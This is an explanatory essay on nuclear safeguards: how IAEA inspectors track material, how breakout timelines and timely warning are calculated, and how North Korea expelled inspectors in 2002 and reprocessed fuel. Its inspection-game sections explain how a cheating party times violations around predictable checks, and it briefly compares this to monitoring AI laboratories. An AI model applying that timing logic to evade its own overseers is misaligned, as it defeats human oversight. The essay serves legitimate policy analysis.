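# Expulsion of international inspectors as a warning of breakout

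## What do inspectors see, and what is lost when they leave?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states use uranium and plutonium for purposes such as power and research, not weapons. Occasionally a state switches off the inspectors' cameras, closes a site or sends everyone home. Other governments then have to judge whether that state is about to build a bomb or is doing something less dangerous, such as bargaining. They faced this question over North Korea in 2002 and 2009, and have faced it over Iran since 2021. The same problem would arise if states admitted foreign observers to one another's AI laboratories, where a lead might take only months to gain.

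The legal basis for most inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards. These are the declarations, seals, cameras, samples and visits that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025. During 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

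The two materials that matter most are plutonium and enriched uranium. Reactors produce plutonium inside their fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Inspectors count uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched.

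### How inspectors keep count

Safeguards start from the state's own records. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state must list all its nuclear material soon after its safeguards agreement enters into force, then report each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurs. It must also submit the design of every nuclear facility, beginning with preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Some states have also accepted an additional protocol, a supplement to the agreement that dates from 1997, after inspectors had discovered undeclared nuclear work in several countries. These states declare further activities, such as fuel-cycle research, nuclear-related manufacturing and equipment exports.

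Inspectors test the books with a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock*

The difference between the recorded and measured inventories should be zero for countable objects such as fuel assemblies. For liquids and powders it almost never is, because every measurement carries some error. At a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. If such a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, the standard deviation would be 8 kg. The agency treats that amount as enough for one bomb, so the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium could pass as ordinary measurement error.

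Seals and cameras help inspectors account for the time between visits. An intact seal on an undamaged container shows that nobody has opened it since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record movement while no inspector is there. At Nyongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, 15 cameras ran around the clock until late 2002, according to the IAEA. Neither tool identifies the material, and a broken seal does not prove theft, since people also break seals by accident. The agency settles such doubts by measuring the material. Some instruments send their data directly to the IAEA in Vienna, but only if the state has agreed to it. Otherwise, inspectors must collect the recordings on site, and the state could withhold them.

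Inspectors may take a little uranium or plutonium for a laboratory to analyse, which checks the declared composition. They also wipe surfaces with ultra-clean cloth to collect dust. Laboratories can examine single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and the mix of isotopes may show that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level its owners declared. Because the dust lingers, a swipe can reveal work that finished before the inspectors arrived, but it is a poor guide to how much material the plant made.

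The system depends on visits, because people have to read the records, check the seals and take the samples. A state normally gets 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, though the IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice. Routine inspectors see only agreed points within a facility. The additional protocol gives inspectors access to more places, sometimes at two hours' notice. In every case, the state has to agree to each inspector before that person can work there.

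### Breakout and sneak-out

A state that wanted a bomb could pursue it through breakout or sneak-out. Breakout is an open or quickly visible dash from a permitted position to a prohibited capability, using known facilities. Sneak-out means reaching the same capability in secret, usually at undeclared sites, while inspections continue elsewhere. Bateman and Acton (2026) discuss both routes in *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* when considering how quickly Iran could get a weapon. Inspectors at declared plants are well placed to notice a breakout, but to detect a sneak-out they depend much more on environmental samples, satellite images and tips from governments.

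Breakout time usually means the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, which is how the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses the term. By that measure, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. But the uranium is still a gas at that point, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses. The state still has to turn the gas into powder, make a metal core, assemble the device and fit it to a delivery system. A State Department official estimated in 2022 that Iran would need about a year for the remaining weapon work, although General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, spoke of "several months" in 2023.

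The one-year breakout estimate on which American negotiators based the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered only declared facilities. The Congressional Research Service points out that the US government had judged Iran more likely to use covert ones, so the estimate that dominated the public debate was for the less likely route. It was still useful to negotiators, who needed some way to compare limits on centrifuges with limits on uranium stocks.

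### How much material, and how fast

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, so a state would need about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. For uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

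The IAEA also estimates conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It bases inspectors' deadlines for detecting a diversion on these times. The conversion times below come from the agency's 2022 glossary. The matching deadlines come from the 2001 edition and apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

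| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency now sets targets state by state, but it still uses the one-month deadline. In a letter of 30 July 2025, it reminded Iran of this deadline for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium and said that a check was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

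In the first row of the table, a state with a stock of metal could finish its weapon parts in ten days, while inspectors working to the deadline might not notice the loss for another three weeks. But for these conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the factories exist, that engineers have tested the processes and that the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready. Few states would start with all of this in place. The IAEA also leaves out the time for moving the material and assembling the weapon, so the figures are better read as cautious planning assumptions than as forecasts.

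### Why a gap is hard to repair

All this depends on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment are. In a hypothetical workshop that can make 100 centrifuge parts a month, an IAEA camera films the parts as they come off the machines. If the state turns the camera off for three months, up to 300 parts will be unaccounted for.

Suppose a workshop could have made up to 300 centrifuge parts while inspectors were away. When they return, the manager shows them 120 new parts and explains that the workshop's machines stood idle for much of the time. That may be true. The inspectors can count the 120, but no visit can prove that the other 180 were never made or show where they went. If each centrifuge needs one such part, 180 centrifuges could be running in an undeclared building. The 300 is an upper limit, not evidence of cheating, but a cautious government has to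 plan for it. A gap in monitoring at a known workshop therefore makes sneak-out harder to rule out. It also makes every later estimate of breakout time less reliable, because nobody outside the state knows how many centrifuges it has.

After an absence, inspectors can verify nuclear material a little more easily than equipment. They can weigh and sample a uranium stock again if the state shows them all of it, but its history may be lost for good. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes such a loss in North Korea (the DPRK). In May 1994 North Korea unloaded a reactor so hastily that inspectors, who still had limited access, could not check whether the fuel was the reactor's first load, as the government claimed. If there had been an earlier load, it could have yielded plutonium that North Korea never declared.

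Inspectors' records of nuclear material can also be interrupted without any decision by the host. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The agency reported that by November it had lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium at the attacked sites and had still not returned to them. An interruption like this creates just as much doubt about the material, but the inspectors' departure is not evidence of the host's intentions.

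### The degrees of ending access

Ending access means any step by which a state stops outside observers from seeing what they saw before. Expulsion is one of the more severe steps. At the mild end, a state leaves the cameras running but withholds the recordings from the agency. This is the easiest step to undo, because inspectors can rebuild the record if the state later hands over a complete and authentic set. Once the state removes the cameras, no new recordings are made, which leaves a gap like the one in the workshop.

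Barring named inspectors is subtler than expelling the whole team. Each inspector needs the state's agreement, so a government can shut out people who know its plants well while still admitting their colleagues. The number of visits may hardly change even as their quality falls.

A state can also close some sites and leave others open. In September 2008 North Korea shut inspectors out of its reprocessing plant, though they stayed at Nyongbyon until the following April. The choice of building is informative because a state gets its plutonium from a reprocessing plant. Access to the remaining sites may be of little use. North Korea allowed some limited checks in 1993, but according to the IAEA, the agency's head reported that December that they no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

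Expelling all inspectors ends the visits and the sampling. Other governments then rely on national technical means, which are their own ways of monitoring a country without its consent, such as satellites and intercepted signals. A satellite can photograph a new roof or a line of lorries but cannot weigh what is inside.

The last step is to leave the treaty, a legal act that does not necessarily end monitoring by itself. The state must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and describe the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only while the state remains a member, so withdrawal ends its duty to let inspectors return.

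States can skip steps on this scale. North Korea went from cutting its first seals to declaring its withdrawal from the treaty in 20 days, whereas Iran cut back monitoring in February 2021 and was still admitting inspectors to some sites in November 2025. The IAEA classes denial of access and tampering with its cameras as possible "anomalies", along with a significant shortfall in a state's nuclear material accounts. An anomaly may result from a diversion, or it may simply prevent inspectors from reaching a conclusion.

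### Three tests of a warning

The end of access must meet three conditions to be useful as a warning of breakout. First, it must be timely, leaving others enough time to decide and act before the prohibited capability exists. The date of an expulsion therefore means little unless one knows how far the state had already progressed.

The second test is whether ending inspectors' access clearly indicates a breakout. If states often end access for other reasons, many of these events will be false alarms. A missed breakout matters as much as a false alarm, and could happen if a state built its weapon at a secret site while keeping inspectors at its declared ones.

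The third is whether anyone can act on the warning. The response window is the time between when others learn of a breakout and when acting no longer helps. In that time, they have to agree on what they have seen and choose a response, such as negotiation, sanctions or an attack. Sanctions can take longer than that to work, and an attacker has to know where the target is.

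## When does a warning come early enough?

In "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (1976; reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons set the wrong threshold. Inspectors looked for diversion, which occurs when a state takes nuclear material out of its declared civilian use. But a state could legally build up plutonium or highly enriched uranium under inspection while designing the rest of the bomb. It would then be within hours or days of a weapon without having diverted anything.

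Wohlstetter compared such a state with the United States in the spring of 1947. American plutonium bombs were then stored in pieces in crates, and the country had no teams skilled enough to assemble one in even several days. Yet everyone regarded the United States as a nuclear power. Under the export rules of 1976, a state that had promised never to build a bomb could legally come closer to exploding one than the United States had been in 1947. American exporters were helping by supplying separated plutonium for research. Between mid-1968 and early 1976, they sent 104 kg to Japan and 349 kg to West Germany, enough for about 13 and 43 weapons by the IAEA's measure of 8 kg per bomb.

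Wohlstetter thought a warning was useful only if it came while a government was still approaching the bomb, "in time for other governments to do something about it". He also noticed that a government could collect the material for civilian reasons and decide on a weapon later, so for years there might be no secret plan to discover.

The nuclear industry replied that plutonium from power reactors made poor bombs. Fuel left in a reactor for long builds up plutonium-240, an isotope that can set off the explosion too early. In 1946 American planners had hoped that this contamination, together with strict international control, would guarantee two or three years' warning. Wohlstetter answered with Robert Oppenheimer's estimate that the Nagasaki bomb had a 12 per cent chance of a disappointing explosion and only a 2 per cent chance of one below 1,000 tons of TNT. More plutonium-240 would make a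 weak explosion more likely, but in that design even a weak one would be around 1,000 tons, with a lethal area of nearly a square mile. A government willing to accept such a weapon would not need the two or three years the planners had hoped for.

### The test that Congress wrote

Two years after the article appeared, Congress put timely warning into law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act covers nuclear material that other countries get from the United States or produce with American fuel and equipment. Before the US government lets a country reprocess this material at a new plant, or approves the transfer of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons, the secretaries of energy and state must judge that doing so would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* requires them to give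 "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a bomb.

The first version, the House bill, was stricter and would have forbidden any approval that failed the warning test, according to *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. The House committee told officials to assume that the other country had already finished all its weapon work except obtaining the material. Ordinary reprocessing failed the test on that assumption, because nobody could count on more than a few days or weeks of warning. The Carter administration objected that such a test might rule out every form of reprocessing, and Congress made warning the most important of several factors instead of a requirement. A Senate report accepted that a strong combination of other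 factors, such as a security agreement with the United States or a stable government, could make up for a lack of warning.

This compromise left open what counted as evidence of timely warning. The first two approvals under the Act concerned plutonium that France had separated from Japanese and Swiss fuel. In its reports to Congress, the Energy Department cited the countries' good records and the safeguards at the receiving sites. Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor of the law, complained that officials had replaced a technical test with a political one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and nuclear exports, also considered the test essentially technical.

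According to GAO, both sides agreed that engineers should estimate how long a country would need to make a bomb from diverted material, and that the time for a diplomatic response depended on politics. They disagreed about how soon the United States would find out about a diversion. Officials argued that in some friendly countries American intelligence would detect a plan before any plutonium moved, so knowledge of a country's politics belonged in the estimate. GAO accepted this as a legal reading of the Act but held that it could not replace the technical assessment, which the two reports lacked.

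The officials were right that a tip-off before the diversion adds time. But an estimate that relies on a government's good intentions is least reliable when that government falls or changes its mind, and the House committee had worried about this kind of "sudden political shock". Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, adds the legal objection that Congress would have had no reason to list timely warning separately if it only restated the general political risk.

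Officials' reading prevailed in practice. In 1987 the Reagan administration submitted an agreement that gave Japan advance permission to reprocess for 30 years, including at plants that did not yet exist. According to Greenberg, GAO found in a second opinion that nobody could vouch for timely warning over such a period. The Senate still voted 53 to 30 against blocking the agreement. Greenberg also points out that the IAEA aims for "timely detection" and does not claim to provide timely warning. Timely detection means noticing a diversion within the time needed to convert the material into bomb parts, so an inspector could meet that goal as late as the day the parts were finished.

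### Counting the days

Leonard Weiss, an aide to Glenn, turned the test into arithmetic. He defined warning time as the time needed to make the bomb minus the time needed to detect the diversion. A warning was timely if it exceeded the time needed to react. It helps to split the reaction in two, because governments can be slow to agree and slow to act for different reasons:

*time left = breakout time − time to detect − time to decide − time to act*

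A positive result means the response takes effect before the state has what it wants. The table uses 30 days for detection, 30 for a decision and 60 for action. The detection figure is roughly the IAEA's deadline for weapon-usable material, and the other two are only illustrative. In the rows marked "open expulsion", the state expels inspectors on the day it begins its breakout, and other governments understand at once what is happening.

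| Case | Breakout time (days) | Detect | Decide | Act | Time left (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months, no announcement | 365 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 245 |
| Twelve months, open expulsion | 365 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 275 |
| One week, no announcement | 7 | 30 | 30 | 60 | −113 |
| One week, open expulsion | 7 | 0 | 30 | 60 | −83 |

The expulsion gives other governments 30 more days in both cases but doesn't change the outcome in either. They would have responded in time without it if breakout takes a year, and they are still almost three months late if it takes a week. On these assumptions, an open expulsion changes the outcome only when breakout takes between 90 and 120 days.

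If governments agree on a response beforehand, an open expulsion can give them enough warning of even a short breakout. Suppose they need two days to confirm their decision and three to carry it out. If a one-week breakout began with an open expulsion, they would finish with two days to spare. If they had to wait 30 days for inspectors to notice the breakout, they would finish 28 days late.

Assuming that detection takes no time is optimistic. A state could work in secret for three weeks before expelling the inspectors, and by then a one-week dash would already be over. Or it could expel them before starting, which would give other governments more time. Those governments may also disagree about what the expulsion means, and then they would spend some of the days saved on detection deciding.

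The result also depends on which step counts as the end of breakout. The one-week figure covers only producing the uranium for one bomb. If the remaining weapon work took another six months, even the unannounced one-week breakout would leave about 67 days on the assumptions in the table. That might be enough time for negotiation or pressure, but it would be less useful to an attacker, since the state could by then have moved the uranium from the enrichment plant to a secret workshop.

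### When the material is already there

Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Henry Sokolski, who founded the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), took Wohlstetter's argument further. They contend that once a state holds weapon-usable material, no inspection can give timely warning, because breakout time is then so short that even instant detection leaves no time to respond. According to NPEC, the IAEA's own director general took the view that the agency can then do little except hope that the state decides against a bomb. NPEC adds that a state could switch a fuel-making plant to bomb-making overnight, and that the plant's accounts could miss many bombs' worth of material each year.

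Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) give hours or days as the time needed to turn separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into bombs. The IAEA's estimate for metal is 7 to 10 days, so a figure of hours only makes sense if most of the weapon is already built. The amount of material needed for a bomb is also disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. On that basis, one bomb would need about 1 kg of plutonium, and a measurement error of 8 kg could hide enough for eight.

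If the argument is right, better inspection won't solve the problem, and the only remedy is to keep countries from obtaining the material. Wohlstetter had proposed this in 1976. Suppliers would refuse to export separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium and the plants that make them. In return, they would offer low-enriched fuel at fair prices and take it back after use.

The US National Academies, in a study of how states might acquire undeclared weapons, concluded that safeguards like the IAEA's should be able to detect any significant diversion. They set open breakout aside because it would itself give timely warning. Other governments would certainly know that something was wrong, but the phrase "timely warning" does not settle whether they would have time to stop it. Daley (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agreements in *Proving the Negative*. If monitors discover a forbidden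 training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

A better reply to Gilinsky and Sokolski is that few states would have the rest of the weapon ready, and intelligence agencies might notice a state acquiring the missing parts. Their argument is weaker the more parts a state lacks, although outsiders may not know which parts those are.

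The argument also applies less directly to plants that make low-enriched uranium. Edwin Lyman, in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded against Diversion*, observes that such plants do not normally handle weapon-usable material. But the state could rearrange its centrifuges to enrich further, or secretly feed a second plant. Either step takes some time, and inspectors may catch the rearrangement. The time needed depends on the number of centrifuges and on how far the state has already enriched its stock.

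### What follows detection

The formula allows for a response but does not guarantee one. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a January 1961 article, "After Detection – What?". He was writing about a proposed nuclear test ban, when most of the debate concerned whether instruments could detect a hidden explosion. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé replied that a government tempted to cheat also considers what will happen once others find out. If it expects to discourage, dodge or survive their reaction, even near-certain detection will not deter it.

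*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), an earlier version, sorted the possible consequences into world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps that restore the previous balance, and steps that go further. By 1961 Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to fade as well, because the injured country would not want to endanger its other policies. He also thought restoring the balance was a weak threat, a case of "heads you lose, tails we're even", because an undetected cheat would get ahead while one who was caught would only be back at the start.

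Deterrence needed a response that left the violator worse off than before. For that, everyone else would have to spend more on defence and accept the risk of a faster arms race, and the violator would have to believe in advance that they were willing to do so.

The response a state expects matters particularly when it expels inspectors. Fear of being caught may still hold back a state that cheats in secret, but one that publicly expels inspectors has already accepted that others will notice, so only the expected response can restrain it.

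When Roberts returned to the question 40 years later, some of Iklé's pessimism was out of date. Treaties now had bodies for handling violations, the UN Security Council played a role, and governments had learned to target sanctions more precisely. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to influence its leaders. But the growth of treaties with many members had created a new problem, because a violation rarely threatens all of them. Roberts found that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Allies had also come to doubt American evidence, and some found it easier to argue about it than to join in penalties. These difficulties make the table's 30 days for a decision look optimistic.

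### How often inspectors need to come

Inspection games are mathematical models in which an inspector chooses when to inspect and a state chooses whether and when to cheat, each anticipating the other. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty did much of this work with nuclear safeguards in mind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of verifying a pause in AI development, cites their 1996 research among models of guaranteed detection, timeliness and deterrence.

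A very small game captures Iklé's point. Suppose a state gains *G* if it finishes its bomb before anyone can stop it, and loses *L* if inspectors catch it in time. If *p* is the chance of catching it in time, cheating does not pay on average when

*p ≥ G / (G + L)*

If a state would lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, the chance must be 80 per cent, and if nobody will punish the state, detection must be certain. Real governments may not weigh averages like this, but in general, the weaker the response a state expects, the better the inspections have to be.

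Other games deal with delay. Suppose inspectors always visit at the end of the year and can make only one other visit during it. The state wants as long as possible between starting to cheat and the next visit. If the extra visit is always at midyear, the state can get six months by starting either on 1 January or just after that visit.

Choosing the inspection date at random doesn't shorten the delay before detection if the state sees the inspectors arrive. The state can start in January if inspectors tend to come late in the year, or wait until they leave if they tend to come early. One of these plans always gives it at least six months on average before it is detected. Random timing does help when the state cannot tell that a check has taken place, as with some satellite observations. The best random timing then cuts the average delay to 1/*e* of a year (*e* ≈ 2.718), or about 4.4 months.

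More visits shorten the delay in either case, but catching a one-week breakout takes a great many. With fixed monthly visits, the state starts as soon as the inspectors leave and finishes about three weeks before they return. If every day instead carries the same one-in-thirty chance of a surprise visit, the average number of visits hardly changes, but there is a 21 per cent chance that one falls within the critical week. By the formula above, that chance deters the state only if the expected loss is nearly four times the gain. To raise the chance to 90 per cent, inspectors would have to come every three or four days on average.

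Such calculations show what each extra visit adds, but governments still have to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that no technical expert had derived either number. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year still allowed underground tests.

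Even visits every three or four days may be too infrequent, because a visit on the seventh day counts as a success although it leaves no time to respond. If governments need five days to decide and act, inspectors must visit within the first two. The one-in-thirty schedule gives a 7 per cent chance of that, and raising the chance to 90 per cent would require visits on about two days in three. At that rate it would be simpler to station inspectors at the plant permanently or install cameras that transmit live.

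## What happened after North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and 2009?

The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously from late 1994 to the end of 2002. According to the IAEA, they usually worked in pairs on two-week missions and could start a surprise inspection within an hour. North Korea could hardly have restarted its plants there unnoticed. In December 2002 it openly announced the restart, cut the seals in front of the inspectors and sent them home. Nobody stopped it during the six months that, by its own account, it then needed to extract the plutonium from its stored reactor fuel.

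### The crisis of 1994

The inspectors were living at Nyongbyon because of an earlier confrontation. In 1992 the IAEA found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, the government refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June, after talks with the United States. In May 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor, in the hasty unloading described earlier.

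In a December 2002 speech, former President Bill Clinton recalled that his administration had drawn up plans to destroy North Korea's reactors and had told the country it would attack unless the nuclear programme ended. Disarmament Diplomacy's *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation* (2003) includes the speech in a day-by-day record of the later crisis.

Former US president Jimmy Carter went to North Korea in June 1994 and calmed the dispute, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactors, reprocessing plant and fuel factory under IAEA monitoring, and eventually dismantle them. In return, an international consortium called KEDO would build it two power reactors that were less suited to bomb-making. Until they were ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

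When North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in May 1994, negotiators had some time because freshly unloaded fuel is too radioactive to reprocess right away. It has to cool first, for about five months by some estimates, according to Squassoni's (2003) report to Congress, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. The two sides reached an agreement in October, about five months after the unloading. American and North Korean technicians later packed the rods into 400 steel canisters and left them in a pond beside the reactor. By December 2002 the fuel had been cooling for more than eight years, so North Korea could reprocess it without waiting for it to cool.

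### How the freeze ended

In early October 2002 James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, visited Pyongyang and confronted officials about a secret uranium enrichment programme. The US government announced on 16 October that the officials had admitted to it. KEDO suspended the oil shipments on 14 November. Two weeks later the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that direct the agency, insisted that North Korea explain the reports. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a specialist blog, later judged that some American officials had oversold the intelligence, but by then the agreement had collapsed.

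On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and would restart its reactors to generate electricity. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and warned two days later that it would act alone if the agency did not. On 21 December North Korean staff cut most of the seals on the reactor (IAEA 2002). They unsealed the spent fuel pond the next day, and the reprocessing plant and fuel factory on 23 and 24 December. They also covered the cameras and turned them to the wall.

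In their last days, the inspectors could see which buildings the staff were opening and count the fresh fuel rods workers were bringing to the reactor. By 27 December they had brought about 2,000 of the 8,000 rods needed to start it, roughly 1,000 more than the day before, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Orders U.N. Nuclear Inspectors to Leave* (2002). David Albright, an outside analyst for the IAEA in the 1990s, told the programme that North Korea's explanation that it needed electricity was "just not credible". The reactor produced very little power, and a government that only wanted electricity had no reason to unseal a reprocessing plant.

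North Korea ordered the inspectors out that same day. They left on 31 December, taking with them the broken seals and the cameras' recordings.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea had given notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, one day before the three months were up, and it argued that only that one day remained to be served (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005).

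This argument defeats the purpose of the notice period. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that the three months should give the Security Council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace. North Korea's way of counting left the Council one day. A fresh notice on 10 January would have taken effect on 10 April. Voice of America reported that when that date came, Japan said it still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because the North had not withdrawn properly. The treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on the question.

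### Eight thousand fuel rods

The rods in the pond held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium. Squassoni counted this as enough for five or six weapons, although by the IAEA's measure of 8 kg per bomb it would be enough for three. The CIA expected North Korea to be able to make five or six weapons by the middle of 2003. Squassoni's shortest timetable was about five months: one to prepare the plant and the fuel, three to reprocess it, and one or two to turn the plutonium into metal and shape a weapon. A slower timetable was ten months. IAEA officials, one of whom had called the plant "extremely primitive" in the 1990s, thought that separating 25 kg could take two years.

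North Korean engineers later said that they had reprocessed all the rods in a single campaign from mid-January to the end of June 2003, working around the clock. They gave the plant's normal capacity as 110 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At that rate, the 50 tonnes from the pond would have taken about five and a half months, so the dates they gave are at least consistent with the stated capacity.

Foreign governments had to follow all this from a distance. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) noted that North Korea was widely regarded as the hardest target for intelligence officers. American satellites photographed trucks at the pond building throughout January, and analysts thought workers were probably loading the rods, though the pictures did not show what went into the trucks. One senior official said the North Koreans had made "no real effort to hide this" (Sanger and Schmitt, 2003, *Satellites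 Said to See Activity at North Korean Nuclear Site*). Commercial images from 15 and 28 January, collected in *Yongbyon (Nyongbyon) Radiochemical Laboratory*, show steam coming from the line that heated the reprocessing plant.

The preparations were therefore visible, but the reprocessing was much harder to confirm. In April, North Korean officials told American diplomats that they had finished reprocessing. The Washington Times (2003) reported that US and South Korean officials could not verify this and suggested it might be a bluff. By North Korea's later account, the plant ran for another two months, so the claim was premature.

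Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a gas that instruments can detect from far away. Early measurements were inconclusive. By July sensors on North Korea's borders were recording raised levels, but some analysts thought the gas came from a second plant hidden in the mountains, according to Voice of America. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) reported that the evidence for such a plant was inconclusive. Other American officials still suspected a bluff because satellites had recorded no activity at Nyongbyon, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Secret nuclear plant detected in North Korea* (2003). On 2 October Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said there was "no evidence" that North Korea had reprocessed the rods, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003). If the engineers' dates are right,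 they had finished reprocessing the rods three months earlier.

An inspector could have checked whether the spent fuel was still in the storage pond by looking into it. Siegfried Hecker, a senior fellow at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, did so on 8 January 2004 with an unofficial delegation. He told the Senate in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004) that many of the fuel canisters were missing or open. When he remarked that others were still closed, his hosts let him choose one at random and open it under water, and it was empty.

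At the reprocessing plant, staff brought Hecker a wooden box with two glass jars. They said one held 200 grams of plutonium metal. That jar was slightly warm in a cold building, as one would expect of plutonium, and a radiation detector responded when someone held it near the box. Hecker could not confirm that the metal was plutonium, that it came from the stored rods or that the plant had run in 2003. He concluded that North Korea could probably make plutonium metal, but he could not judge from what he saw or the people he met whether it could build a bomb.

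Hecker suspected that the North Koreans had invited the delegation because they thought the United States did not believe them. A year after expelling the inspectors, they wanted a credible witness, and they were disappointed that his conclusions were not firmer. A vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, also worried aloud that the United States might use Hecker's findings as a pretext for an attack.

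North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) treats the metal in the jar as plutonium from the stored rods and writes that North Korea used this plutonium in the test. The test came just over 45 months after the inspectors left and about 39 months after reprocessing reportedly ended.

### What other governments did with the warning

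The table lists North Korea's steps alongside those of the IAEA and the Security Council, with time counted from the notice of 12 December. The reprocessing dates are the ones North Korea gave.

| Date | Event | Days since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the restart | 0 |
| 31 December 2002 | The inspectors leave | 19 |
| 6 January 2003 | The IAEA Board calls for their return | 25 |
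| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the treaty | 29 |
| Mid-January 2003 | Reprocessing begins | about 34 |
| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA Board refers the case to the Security Council | 62 |
| 9 April 2003 | The Council expresses "concern" | 118 |
| 30 June 2003 | Reprocessing ends | 200 |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device | 1,397 |
| 14 October 2006 | The Council imposes sanctions | 1,402 |

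If governments had needed 30 days to decide and 60 to act, they would have finished 110 days before the plant reprocessed the last rod. The warning was timely by that measure, but the options narrowed during those months. The rods were in one known pond until workers began to move them in January. After that, the reprocessing plant was the obvious target. Once the plutonium had left the plant, it could have been almost anywhere in North Korea, which had as many as 15,000 underground sites by one American estimate.

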